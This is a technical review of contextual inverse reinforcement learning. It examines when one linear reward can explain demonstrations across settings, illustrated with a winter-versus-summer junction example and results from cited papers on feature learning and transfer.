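# Learning one reward from demonstrations in many contexts: the shared linear reward assumption and what it costs when it fails

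## Demonstrations, rewards and contexts: the background

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they did. An algorithm, the learner, receives demonstrations, which are sequences of situations and the actions that a person or another program (the demonstrator) took in them. It returns a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation, chosen so that the demonstrations make sense as an attempt to score well. Often the demonstrations come from several settings that differ in layout or in how the world responds to an action. The usual assumption is then that a single reward function, a weighted sum of a few measured quantities, explains the demonstrations in every setting. If this holds, each setting adds evidence about the same few weights, but if the goals differ between settings, the learner blends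 them into a reward function that may suit none of the settings.

### A junction in summer and in winter

*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) describes expert drivers who turn at a junction in summer and in winter. This example introduces most of the vocabulary.

At each moment the car is in a state s, which includes its position, its speed and the positions of other cars. The driver takes an action a, such as braking or holding speed. The dynamics P(s′|s,a) give the probability of each next state s′. Each action also has a reward r(s,a), a single number we use to represent what the driver cares about. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount γ between 0 and 1, so the total reward is finite even if the drive never ends.

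A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value V(s) is the expected discounted total of rewards for a driver who starts in s and follows π:

V(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

The action value Q(s,a) is the same total for a driver who takes a first and follows the policy afterwards.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the driver loses 1 point for each second of delay and 20 points for a skid into the junction. Braking early adds two seconds of delay and never ends in a skid. Braking late adds no delay, but the car skids with probability 0.01 on dry asphalt and 0.5 on ice. The discount hardly matters over so short a stretch, so braking late is worth −0.2 in summer and −10 in winter, while braking early is worth −2 in either season. The best action is therefore to brake late in summer and early in winter, although the driver's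 reward is the same all year.

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, dynamics, a reward and a discount, along with a distribution over starting states that rarely matters here. The junction example needs two such processes. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) defines the general form, a contextual Markov decision process, as a family of decision processes with the same states and actions. Each context c corresponds to one member, with its own dynamics P_c and, in the general definition, its own reward r_c. At the junction, the context is the season, and only P_c changes.

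The season is treated as context rather than as part of the state because it stays fixed for the whole trip. Hallak and colleagues point out that including it in the state would split the enlarged set of states into pieces with zero probability of moving from one to another, and the model would generalise less well. In a medical example from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019) similarly treat a patient's heart rate and blood pressure as the state, and age and weight as the context.

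Researchers have fixed the reward across contexts for different reasons. Hallak and colleagues did it to simplify the writing, and they considered the problem just as hard with a fixed reward. Vuorio and colleagues did it because they assume that all the tasks have a common goal, such as driving safely at a junction. Belogolovsky and colleagues instead let the reward depend on the context.

### Inferring the reward instead of copying the driver

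The modern literature starts with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which sought to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, both to acquire skills from experts and to find out what natural systems are optimising. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the question to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether the coefficients of a quadratic cost can be recovered by observing a controller that is optimal for it.

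The obvious alternative to learning a reward is imitation, which fits a map from states to actions by supervised learning. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) objected to the crudest form of imitation, retracing the expert's path, because the pattern of traffic on a highway is different each time. The problem is worse at the junction, where a learner that has copied the summer driver brakes late on ice.

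"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" bases its case for learning the reward on what it calls a presupposition of the whole field of reinforcement learning, that reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". One of its experiments, which bears on succinctness, used grids of 128 by 128 cells in which moves failed 30% of the time. A policy for such a grid needs an entry for each of 16,384 cells, while the reward needed one number for each of 64 square blocks, and most of those numbers were zero. A learner that inferred the reward came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. A learner that copied the expert's action wherever it had seen one, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more demonstrations.

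That is decent evidence for brevity but no evidence about transfer, because the expert and learner worked in the same grid. Cao and colleagues borrow their argument for transfer from economics. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules shift when their circumstances do, so a model fitted to the old rules fails when a government changes its policy. Predicting behaviour in a changed environment therefore requires the specific reward that people face, not just any reward that reproduces their past behaviour.

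### Linear rewards and feature expectations

Ng and Russell already approximated the reward by a linear function when there were too many states to list. Abbeel and Ng built their whole method on that form:

r(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + w₂φ₂(s,a) + …

The reward features φ(s,a) are measured quantities, and the weights w set the trade-offs between them. At the junction, φ₁ is the number of seconds lost, φ₂ is 1 during a skid and 0 otherwise, and w = (−1, −20). (Abbeel and Ng mostly used features of the state alone, but their method also works with features of state and action together.) Linearity by itself rules out very little, because any reward is linear if every state-action pair has its own feature. It becomes a substantial restriction when there are few features.

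The form is convenient because expectations pass straight through it. Define the feature expectations of a policy as the expected discounted sum of its features:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀,a₀) + γ φ(s₁,a₁) + γ² φ(s₂,a₂) + … ].

The value of the policy, averaged over starting states, is then w·μ(π). Braking early has feature expectations (2, 0) in both seasons. Braking late has (0, 0.01) in summer and (0, 0.5) in winter. So the season enters through μ and the driver's wishes enter through w. (Successor features are the same sum counted from a particular state and action, which gives Q instead of V.)

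Abbeel and Ng used this to avoid needing the true weights. If the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, the two policies differ in value by at most ε for every weight vector of length at most 1, including the true one. Their algorithm therefore finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the set. It repeats these steps until the margin falls to ε.

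Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm in a driving simulator with 15 features, which recorded the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in it. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the learned policy reproduced the style every time. The algorithm gave collisions a weight of −0.077 for the "nice" driver, who avoided other cars, and +0.234 for the "nasty" one, who hit as many as possible. These weights look sensible, but Abbeel and Ng note that their theory guarantees nothing about them. It guarantees only performance in the environment where the expert drove. That is enough for someone who wants a good driver on the same road, but the lack of a guarantee on the weights is the main problem for someone who wants to use them on a different road.

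### The soft-optimal demonstrator

Real demonstrators make mistakes. If a learner assumes perfect choices, then a single detour has probability zero under any reward that makes the detour even slightly worse than the direct route, and the only rewards left may be silly ones. The standard repair is a soft-optimal demonstrator, who picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value divided by a temperature λ:

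π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(s,a′)/λ).

Every action now has some chance of being chosen, but mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, and the temperature λ sets how much rarer. With λ = 1 and the numbers above, the driver brakes late 86% of the time in summer and about three times in ten thousand in winter. With λ = 4, the driver brakes late 61% of the time in summer and 12% in winter. As λ falls towards zero, the driver becomes a perfect optimiser, and as λ grows, the choices become close to equally likely.

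The literature contains two versions of this formula, which differ in what Q means. In the simpler one, which Vuorio and colleagues use, Q is the value of taking the action and then behaving perfectly. In the other, the demonstrator's future choices are soft too. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive it from a demonstrator who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness (the entropy of the choices). With a temperature included, the values satisfy

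Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)], V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ).

The second line is a softened maximum over actions. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show the difference with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. The simple version splits the probability evenly at the first fork, so the lone route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The softened maximum adds value for the extra option beyond the fork, so each route gets a third when there is no discounting.

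Ziebart and colleagues also compared the two ideas on real drivers. They used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles in twelve weeks, and described each stretch of road by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns. The destination served as a context, and they fitted one set of weights to all the training trips, assuming that the weights did not depend on the destination. On held-out trips, the most likely route under their model overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8% of the distance, against 77.3% for the simple version and 72.4% for a rule that predicts the fastest route. The choice between the two versions therefore makes a small difference to route prediction.

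Doubling every reward makes a soft-optimal demonstrator less random, as Gleave and Toyer note, but does not change a perfect demonstrator's behaviour. The frequency of a soft-optimal demonstrator's mistakes therefore carries information about the size of the weights. However, behaviour depends only on the ratio w/λ, so doubling the temperature λ as well cancels the effect. A learner has to fix λ before it can infer the scale of the weights.

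### Why one behaviour fits many rewards

The central difficulty is that a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal, which Ng and Russell called "degeneracy". The extreme case is a reward that is the same everywhere, such as zero, which makes every action equally good and therefore any behaviour optimal. Assuming that the demonstrator is soft-optimal usually rules out this case, because a soft-optimal demonstrator would choose uniformly at random under a constant reward, and most demonstrators visibly don't. But adding the same number to every reward still doesn't change behaviour in a task that never ends, because every policy gains the same total. At best, the data can identify the reward up to a constant, which means they determine it except for that added number.

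There is a larger source of ambiguity. Reward can move between now and later without any effect on what the demonstrator does. Take any function h that assigns a number, its potential, to each state, and set

r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a) + γ h(s′) − h(s).

This is potential shaping. Each step adds a discounted h(s′) that the next step subtracts, so the added terms cancel along any sequence of states, except for −h(s₀). That term depends only on the starting state, so the demonstrator's actions don't affect it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, no other change is guaranteed to preserve it without further assumptions about the decision process. Gleave and Toyer give the proof that shaping also leaves soft-optimal behaviour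 unchanged.

For a soft-optimal demonstrator with known dynamics, two rewards produce the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping and by a redistribution of reward among the possible next states that keeps each action's average the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves this for both versions of the formula. Rewards of the form r(s,a) don't depend on the next state, so only shaping remains. Cao and colleagues show how much freedom this leaves. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k−1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The remaining n numbers, one potential per state, are free, and more demonstrations under the same dynamics cannot determine them.

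The junction example shows how this can mislead a learner. If the skid has a potential of −20 and every other state has a potential of zero, the shaped reward penalizes the driver for entering the skid but not for being in it. Averaged over where the car ends up on ice, this is a 10-point penalty for braking late. A learner that has seen only winter driving, and whose features include whether the driver braked late, may therefore conclude that this driver dislikes late braking itself and is indifferent to skids. This conclusion fits every winter demonstration perfectly, but in summer it makes braking early look better by 8 points, when braking late is actually better for the driver by 1.8. A few summer demonstrations would have revealed the mistake.

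## What the shared linear reward assumption says, and which tasks fit it

A few summer demonstrations correct the learner's mistake at the junction only if the driver cares about the same things in both seasons. Vuorio and colleagues write this requirement down as a formal assumption. For every context c,

r_c(s,a) = w·φ(s,a), with r_min ≤ w·φ(s,a) ≤ r_max.

The learner knows the features φ in advance and has to find the weights w, which have no subscript c because they are the same in every context. The assumption is still in use. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) makes nearly the same one, but limits the lengths of φ and w instead of limiting the reward.

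The formula combines four assumptions: the reward is bounded, it is linear in the features, the learner has the features in advance, and the weights do not depend on the context. A task can satisfy some of these and violate others.

### Bounded rewards

Boundedness is the mildest claim. Together with the discount, it keeps every value finite. Vuorio and colleagues also use the bounds to set the reward for exploring. Their demonstrators already know the context and never explore to discover it, so the demonstrations contain no evidence about how much to penalize exploration. The algorithm rescales the inferred reward to fit between r_min and r_max, and the designer then sets the reward for exploring as a multiple of r_max. In one test problem, Vuorio and colleagues used a range of −100 to 10, which they call arbitrary.

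Any task with finitely many states and actions meets this condition. A penalty on the squared distance from the lane centre violates it if the distance can grow without limit, but capping the distance easily fixes this.

### Linear in the features

Linearity lets the learner separate the dynamics from the demonstrator's wishes, as the feature expectations did at the junction. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, do the same for action values. For a fixed policy in context c,

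Q_c(s,a) = ψ_c(s,a)·w,

where ψ_c(s,a) are the policy's successor features. If the weights change, the learner can revalue the same policy with one multiplication per feature, without simulating anything again. The catch is that the best policy usually changes with the weights, and its successor features change with it. Vuorio and colleagues therefore alternate between updating w and updating ψ_c.

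Their other reason for linearity is convex optimisation, in which a downhill search cannot get stuck in a dip above the lowest point. If ψ_c is held fixed, fitting w to the demonstrator's choices is a form of logistic regression, which is convex. Villin and colleagues get convexity without holding anything fixed, by using the version of the soft-optimal demonstrator whose future choices are also soft. In essence, they minimise the difference between the best soft value attainable under w and w times the demonstrator's average feature totals. The best soft value is convex because it is a maximum over policies of expressions that are each linear in w apart from a constant, and subtracting a linear term keeps it convex.

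Barreto and colleagues call the linear form "not restrictive" because the reward itself could be one of the features. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) objects that successor features approximate values well only if the reward is linear in the features. This objection is the one that matters for inverse reinforcement learning, because the learner doesn't know the reward and so can't use it as a feature.

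The junction task's reward is linear, with one weight for seconds lost and one for skids. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun built a highway task that breaks the linear assumption. The driver goes as fast as possible, but avoids exceeding twice the speed of traffic when within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. The features include the car's speed and, separately, its distance from the police. A weighted sum of these can't express the rule, because it has to reward or penalise a given speed by the same amount at every distance.

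When the features were split into discrete steps, the older methods, including the linear ones, did only modestly worse than Levine and colleagues' nonlinear method on the roads where the demonstrations took place, but far worse on new roads. Testing only on the original roads would have missed most of this gap. Levine and colleagues chose the task to be hard for linear methods, and they expect those methods to do about as well as theirs when good features are available.

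### Features known in advance

When the features are known, the learner only has to find a few weights. Vuorio and colleagues don't require perfect features, and they allow an earlier learning step to produce them without reward labels. But *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out that learning only the weights doesn't solve the problem of choosing the features.

Route choice in a city nearly satisfies this claim, because a map lists road types and turns. Fruit picking can violate it. In an example from Vuorio and colleagues, a person reaches for a fruit that looks ripe but leaves it on the branch if it feels too hard. A feature list built from camera images would not include hardness, so no choice of weights could explain why the picker took one fruit and left another that looked the same.

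A missing feature can also look like a change of weights. *Contextual Reliability* (2023) considers predicting a car's speed from the speed of the vehicle in the next lane. The two speeds are generally correlated, but the best predictor relies on different features depending on whether there is a pedestrian crossing. A plausible reason is that a neighbour who slows down at a crossing may have seen a pedestrian. If so, the driver wants the same thing everywhere, and the neighbour's speed matters more at crossings only because the features leave out the pedestrian.

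### Weights that do not depend on the context

This assumption is justified by a common goal, so it fits best when contexts differ only in their physics or layout. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013) gives the example of an agent whose goal is always to swing a bat, while hidden parameters change how the world responds. Villin and colleagues suggest a robotics lab that varies the mass or friction of objects, and a driving simulator that varies road conditions.

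Maze tasks also fit the assumption. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) describe a person who walks to a target while a partner unlocks doors. The partner's choices change the layout but not the target. Even so, when Kleine Büning and colleagues inferred the reward from one layout at a time, they got a different estimate from each.

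So a common goal doesn't guarantee that the learner will find it. In experiments from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the true goal stayed the same, but the agent had to pass a wall on the left during training and on the right during testing. A learned reward that depended only on the state still led the agent to the goal. Learned rewards that also depended on the action encouraged the old path, which was now blocked.

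The shared reward assumption fails most plainly when the goal changes between tasks. *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs Transferable Model-based RL in a Handful of Trials* (2020) extends the bat-swinging framework to such cases, including tasks with different goal positions or target speeds. Barreto and colleagues study the opposite of the shared-reward setting, where the dynamics stay fixed and the reward weights change. Their example is an animal that values water more when thirsty and food more when hungry.

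Social norms are a subtler case. In *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, Guo, Wang and colleagues note that a privacy norm applies when a domestic robot enters a bathroom where someone may be present, but not when it enters the kitchen. They also simulate a waiter who should approach guests who want a drink and keep away from those who don't. If the features record only the waiter's position, they don't show whether approaching a guest is good or bad at that moment.

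It is harder to say whether real driving fits the assumption. In *Driving Style Encoder*, Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) recorded human driving in Hamburg and described it with 15 hand-made features. They argue that keeping to the lane centre matters on straight roads, while drivers should be free to deviate on bends. During training, a single set of reward weights cut the expected distance between planned and human driving by 60%. A mixture of several sets cut it by 74%, and a neural network that predicted new weights for each planning step cut it by 78%.

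This is only weak evidence that the drivers' priorities changed. The figures come from the training data, where a more flexible model should fit better anyway, and the methods started from different distances. Rosbach and colleagues also picked situations where driving objectives conflict. A missing feature, such as how far the driver can see around the bend, could produce the same pattern.

### What the setting assumes besides

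The states and actions must be the same in every context, or φ(s,a) would have no common meaning. Moving a wall between contexts is allowed, because a blocked square can remain in the list of states even if nobody can enter it. Adding a trailer to a car changes the set of states, because each state must then include the trailer's angle, which cars without trailers don't have.

The demonstrator must also know the context and act well in it. Vuorio and colleagues assume that each expert behaves optimally in its own context, so the dynamics can explain any difference in behaviour. The junction example satisfies this assumption if the driver can see the ice. Suppose the ice is invisible and the driver brakes late, as in summer. Braking late on ice causes a skid half the time, and braking early loses 2 points. A learner that assumes an informed, optimal driver must infer that the penalty for a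 skid is less than 4 points, when it is really 20.

An expert's ordinary carelessness does less harm if the learner allows for it. Villin and colleagues assume a soft-optimal expert with a known temperature. If the assumed temperature is wrong, their transfer guarantees still hold, with an added error proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

### Making any reward shared by redescribing it

A designer can always turn a reward that depends on the context into one that doesn't by including the context in the state or the features. Suppose a driver gains 2 points by driving fast along a street. Near a school, the danger subtracts 10 points, so driving fast is worth −8 there. Driving slowly is worth 0 everywhere.

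Let φ₁ be 1 when the car is going fast, and let φ₂ be 1 when it is near a school. The weight w₁ must be 2 on streets without schools and −8 on streets with schools. The weight on φ₂ can't make up for this difference because it adds the same amount whether the driver goes fast or slowly, so the two kinds of street can't share a reward that is linear in these two features.

If we replace φ₂ with the product φ₁φ₂, which is 1 only when the car is going fast near a school, the weights (2, −10) give the right reward on every street. The driver's wishes and behaviour have not changed, so asking whether a reward is shared makes sense only once the states and features are fixed.

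The same trick works in general. Take m contexts and d features, and let w^(c) be the weights in context c. Make one copy of the feature list for each context, and set every copy to zero except the one for the current context:

Φ(s,a,c) = (0, …, φ(s,a), …, 0), W = (w^(1), …, w^(m)).

Then W·Φ(s,a,c) = w^(c)·φ(s,a), so a single long list of weights W gives the correct reward in every context.

Sometimes a designer can achieve this without adding weights. Vuorio and colleagues adapt a puzzle in which one door hides a tiger and another hides gold, and the context determines which is which. If the reward came from opening the left door, it would be −100 in one context and 10 in the other. Instead, they give the tiger and the gold their own states, with the same rewards in both contexts, so the context affects only where each door leads. If a feature measures the distance to the assigned target,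 the same weight works for every target, provided the learner knows where the target is.

### What redescription costs

Copying the whole feature list is the expensive version. It needs md weights where the shared reward needed d, so the 15 features and four kinds of driving situation in the Hamburg experiment would require 60 weights instead of 15. The demonstrations D_c from context c also inform only that context's copy, because every other copy is zero there. The log-likelihood splits into separate terms:

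log p(D|W) = log p(D₁|w^(1)) + … + log p(D_m|w^(m)).

Fitting W is therefore the same as fitting each context alone, and the learner has no evidence about the reward in a new context. The contexts share a reward only if the learner adds a further assumption that links the copies, as explicit models of context-dependent reward do.

The full ambiguity from potential shaping also returns. A car can't pass from summer to winter mid-trip, so the potential function can differ between the seasons without affecting behaviour. Winter demonstrations therefore can't resolve the ambiguity that remains after summer demonstrations. A related non-identification theorem covers exogenous variables, which are parts of the state, such as the weather, that evolve regardless of what the agent does.

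The school example leaves much less to learn because it adds only one product. Streets without schools determine w₁ = 2, and streets with schools determine the sum of the two weights, −8. If the driver also cares about skids, evidence from every street can still help estimate a single skid weight, because the streets have that feature in common.

Writing the context into the state also makes planning slower. In Guo and colleagues' simulation, the waiter moves on a 15 by 15 grid, which gives 225 positions. Each of the five guests may or may not want service, so there are 32 contexts and 7,200 combined states. The computation in a planning step grows with the square of the number of states, so it increases about a thousandfold if guests can change their minds along the way. If the context stays fixed, the planner can treat each context separately, and the computation increases only 32 times.

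A well-chosen feature can avoid much of this. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) consider a robot that can pass freely over a cold stove but should keep away from a hot one. They argue that the user's preference for safety over efficiency is constant, and that heat changes only how much distance from the stove matters. So they learn a "calibrated" distance that accounts for heat and should have the same value at every position when the stove is off. One weight on this feature covers every temperature, so the robot can apply what it learns near a warm stove to a hot one.

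To learn each calibrated feature, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues first asked simulated users 100 questions about which of two states better respected the original feature. Their method then needed about a tenth as many questions about overall preferences as competing methods to reach the same accuracy. But the simulated users' rewards were defined to be linear in calibrated features, so the experiment couldn't test whether people's preferences have this form. Some learned features also failed to become flat when the stove was off, the motivating case.

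People also disagreed about the calibration. In a study with 12 participants, six shared a general view of how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and the other six described five different variations. A calibrated feature one person teaches may therefore be wrong for another.

### Questions to settle before collecting data

1. What differs between the contexts, and does each difference change what the actions lead to, what the demonstrator wants, or both?
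2. Would the demonstrator accept the same trade-offs everywhere? At the junction, this means asking how many seconds the driver would give up to avoid a skid in each season. If the answers differ, could a missing feature explain why?
3. Does any feature matter only in combination with another, as speed does near a school?
4. Which contexts will provide evidence about each weight? If only one context informs a weight, the other demonstrations won't help to estimate it.
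5. Can the same states and actions describe every context?
6. Will the demonstrator know the context before acting, and have enough practice to act well in it?

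## Obtaining reward features without reward labels

Anyone who has driven can list seconds lost and skids as the features at the junction. The features are harder to list for a walking robot whose state consists of joint angles and velocities, or for a car whose input is camera images. Several methods therefore build the features from data, most of them without reward labels, which are records of how much reward the demonstrator received at each step.

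### What the features must do

The features must span the true reward, which means that some weighted sum of them equals it for every state and action, give or take a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. In a finite task, the features can be written as a table with one row for each state-action pair and one column for each feature. The true reward, written as an extra column, must then be a weighted sum of the feature columns, up to that constant.

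Each feature must also mean the same thing in every context. "Braked late" does not, because the risk of braking late changes with the season. This is why the learner that had seen only winter driving went wrong.

Having few features also helps. A designer could instead use one-hot indicators, giving every state its own feature that is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. These span every reward that depends only on the state, and their meaning never changes. But they need one weight per state, and what the learner finds out about one state doesn't carry over to similar ones. Vuorio and colleagues used one-hot indicators in their tiger-and-gold puzzle, which is small enough for them to work, but this provides no evidence about the learned features that their method also allows.

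Most methods that learn features for inverse reinforcement learning are unsupervised only in the loose sense that nobody supplies reward labels. They still rely on the demonstrators being experts, whereas a strictly unsupervised method would accept any record of states and actions, including one of random driving.

### One feature map for every context

Suppose a learner trains one feature map on summer driving and another on winter driving. Both maps find the right quantities, but the summer map lists seconds before skids and the winter map lists them in the opposite order. The learner infers the weights (−1, −20) from summer demonstrations and applies them to the winter features, so it subtracts 1 point for a skid and 20 points for each second. On ice, it brakes late because it values braking late at −0.5 and braking early at −40, when the true values are −10 and −2.

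Reordering is only the simplest case. For any invertible matrix A, the features Aφ with the weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw give exactly the same rewards as φ with w:

(A⁻¹)ᵀw · Aφ(s,a) = w·φ(s,a).

Separate training runs can produce different matrices A. Equal weights then no longer mean equal rewards, and a difference in weights no longer shows that the driver's wishes changed. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay faced this problem when plotting their results in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*. Infinitely many feature lists fitted equally well, so they aligned theirs with the true features before comparing weights. This alignment isn't possible with real demonstrations, because the true features aren't available.

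Training one map on all the contexts together avoids the problem, because whatever A this produces is the same in every context. A designer who already has separate maps can instead join their feature lists end to end and use the combined list in every context, though this requires more weights.

### Compressing the states of several contexts

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a state into a few numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the state from them. A variational autoencoder also keeps the distribution of these numbers close to a standard bell curve, which limits how much detail they can hold.

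In *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, Gui and Doshi (2025) use one encoder for all contexts and a separate decoder for each. The encoder can then drop details peculiar to one context, because that context's decoder can restore them. A discriminator network classifies the compressed states as the expert's or the learner's. Its training also adjusts the encoder, so the features keep what distinguishes expert behaviour. They then fit a small reward network to the discriminator's scores, train the learner in each context with the new reward, and repeat the cycle.

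The method needs 50 expert trajectories from each context, with states but no actions or rewards, and a simulator in which the learner can practise. The expert's trajectories must be identified as such, so the method is unsupervised only in the loose sense.

Gui and Doshi tested it on Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with a different leg disabled in each training context. They compressed 17 state variables into 10 features. They then trained a new runner from scratch on the learned reward and scored it by the true one:

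| Source of demonstrations | Rear leg disabled | Front leg disabled | No disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear leg disabled | 4,867 | 533 | 3,159 |
| Front leg disabled | 832 | 5,319 | 3,352 |
| No disability | 2,684 | 3,018 | 6,212 |
| Both disabled-leg contexts | 4,404 | 4,359 | 5,835 |
| Expert's own score | 5,052 | 5,499 | 6,420 |

The reward learned from two contexts together worked much better for the healthy runner than the reward learned from either alone, but somewhat worse in the contexts that supplied the demonstrations. The best rival method scored 4,513 on the healthy runner. When Gui and Doshi removed the autoencoder's reconstruction objective, scores in the training contexts stayed above 4,000 but the score on the healthy runner fell to 1,084, so features good enough for imitating the experts can still transfer poorly.

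This result is less reassuring because it depends on a setting that controls how strongly the training smooths the discriminator. Reducing it from 10 to 1 raised the scores in both training contexts, to 4,646 and 4,602, but cut the score on the healthy runner to 3,228. A designer who couldn't measure the true reward in the new context would have preferred 1, the setting that did worse there. The paper also gives the best score as 4,746 in one passage but 5,835 in its tables, and the lower figure would leave only a small lead over the rival.

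The reward here is a neural network applied to the features, so the experiment doesn't show that a weighted sum would be enough. Gui and Doshi came closer to testing this on Ant, a four-legged robot, when they gave the learned features to a method that matches the expert's successor features. The method did well in the training contexts but scored 72 and 53 in two new ones, where experts scored over 3,300. They attribute the low scores to successor features that they had not retrained for the new dynamics, so the result doesn't show whether the reward features were adequate.

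The method also depends on what the training contexts contain. In another Ant experiment, leg 0 was disabled in both training contexts and was the only working leg in the new one. The method scored 152 in the new context, compared with 1,655 for the expert. One expert demonstration from the new context raised the method's score to 1,397.

### Choosing from a list of formulas

A designer can also write down many simple formulas and use the demonstrations to select among them. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with every state variable and every product of two variables, including squares. This gives d + d(d+1)/2 candidates for d variables, or 14 for four variables. A learner that matches the expert's average on every candidate also matches the mean and covariance of the states the expert visits.

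The products matter for the linear assumption because the candidate list would include the one that made the reward linear in the school example.

The selection step uses the link between reward and probability. In the simplest maximum entropy model, a trajectory τ with feature totals φ(τ) has

log p(τ) = w·φ(τ) − log Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A feature that contributes to the reward should therefore help predict log p(τ). Baimukashev and colleagues estimate how common each state is in the demonstrations and multiply these probabilities along each trajectory. They then rank each candidate by how well its total predicts the logarithm of the result, and keep the best.

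In CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a cart, the selected features led to an average score of 454.9 out of 500, compared with 114.7 for all the candidates, 92.9 for features picked by hand, and 8.4 for the state variables alone. On the other two tasks, the selected features did about as well as the full list of candidates.

*Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024) added third-order terms and moved to larger simulated robots. Its rewards had 10 to 20 parameters and produced better policies on all four robots than neural networks with 609 parameters. On Half Cheetah, the learned reward had a correlation of 0.78 with the true one across 150 trajectories. This version also used poor trajectories from a briefly trained agent. Training that agent requires some reward, so the experiment uses more reward information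 than the title suggests.

Fixed formulas have an advantage over learned encoders because they are the same in every context. However, neither study learned a reward under one set of dynamics and used it under another. Selecting features with several contexts would also need care, because the constant Z depends on the dynamics and so becomes Z_c. If the learner pools all trajectories, a feature can seem relevant only because it is more common in contexts where trajectories have higher probabilities. Subtracting each context's averages before comparing trajectories removes this effect.

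A harder problem is that states can be common for reasons unrelated to reward. Skids happen more often on ice, whether or not drivers mind them. A method that infers reward from how often states occur can attribute the extra skids to drivers' preferences instead of the ice.

### Using changes in what the demonstrator wants

Shehab and colleagues don't need a candidate list. They assume known dynamics, a soft-optimal demonstrator with temperature 1, and a reward that changes over time. At each time t, the rewards that explain the policy are

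r_t(s,a) = log π_t(a|s) + h_t(s) − γ E[h_{t+1}(s′)],

where the potentials h_t are free, as in potential shaping. Shehab and colleagues write the rewards at successive times as the columns of a matrix. If two features are enough to express all of them, the matrix has rank 2. Finding the fewest features therefore means choosing potentials that make the rank as low as possible. This is hard to do exactly, so they minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is a convex problem.

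Shehab and colleagues tried this on a 5 by 5 grid with a home square and a water square, where the demonstrator's interest in each drifted over 50 steps. The method recovered both features. The learned reward also transferred when they blocked some passages. Demonstrations from the true optimal policy had an average log-likelihood of −1.252 under the transferred policy, against −1.250 under the true one. Keeping the old policy gave −1.285, and two older reward-learning methods did even worse. With sticky squares, the gap to the true policy was larger, −1.244 against −1.222, but the method still did best.

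These transfer tests used the demonstrator's exact policy as input. Real demonstrations only give an estimate of that policy, and an accurate estimate may need a lot of data. In a related experiment on the same grid, Shehab and colleagues tried to detect five moments at which the reward changed. They found all five with 8 million trajectories, but only about one on average with 200,000.

The method needs no labels, but it can't separate the features if the demonstrator always wants the same thing. The columns can then all be identical, so the lowest possible rank is 1 and the method returns the entire reward as a single feature, with seconds and skids mixed in fixed proportions.

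*Basis for Intentions* also uses changing goals, but with reward labels. Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022), in *Basis for Intentions*, first train an agent on several tasks with the same dynamics and different rewards. One network supplies the features φ for all the tasks, and each task k has its own weights w_k. Training minimises the error in

r_k(s,a) ≈ w_k·φ(s,a).

The agent then watches an expert pursue a new goal. It starts with the average of the earlier weights and adjusts that average to fit the demonstrations. In a fruit-picking grid and two driving simulators, this approach beat the final performance of the other methods with under a third of the demonstrations. In the fruit task, though, the agent still fell 15 points short of the expert's score of 40 after 10,000 demonstrations.

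This method isn't unsupervised in either sense, and Abdulhai and colleagues note that someone must design training tasks relevant to the demonstrations. If none of those tasks penalises skids, nothing in training makes the features represent them. Because the features are fitted to rewards rather than dynamics, they might still work when the dynamics change. A designer could learn the features from tasks with varied goals and then infer one set of weights from demonstrations under varied dynamics, but Abdulhai and colleagues kept the dynamics fixed.

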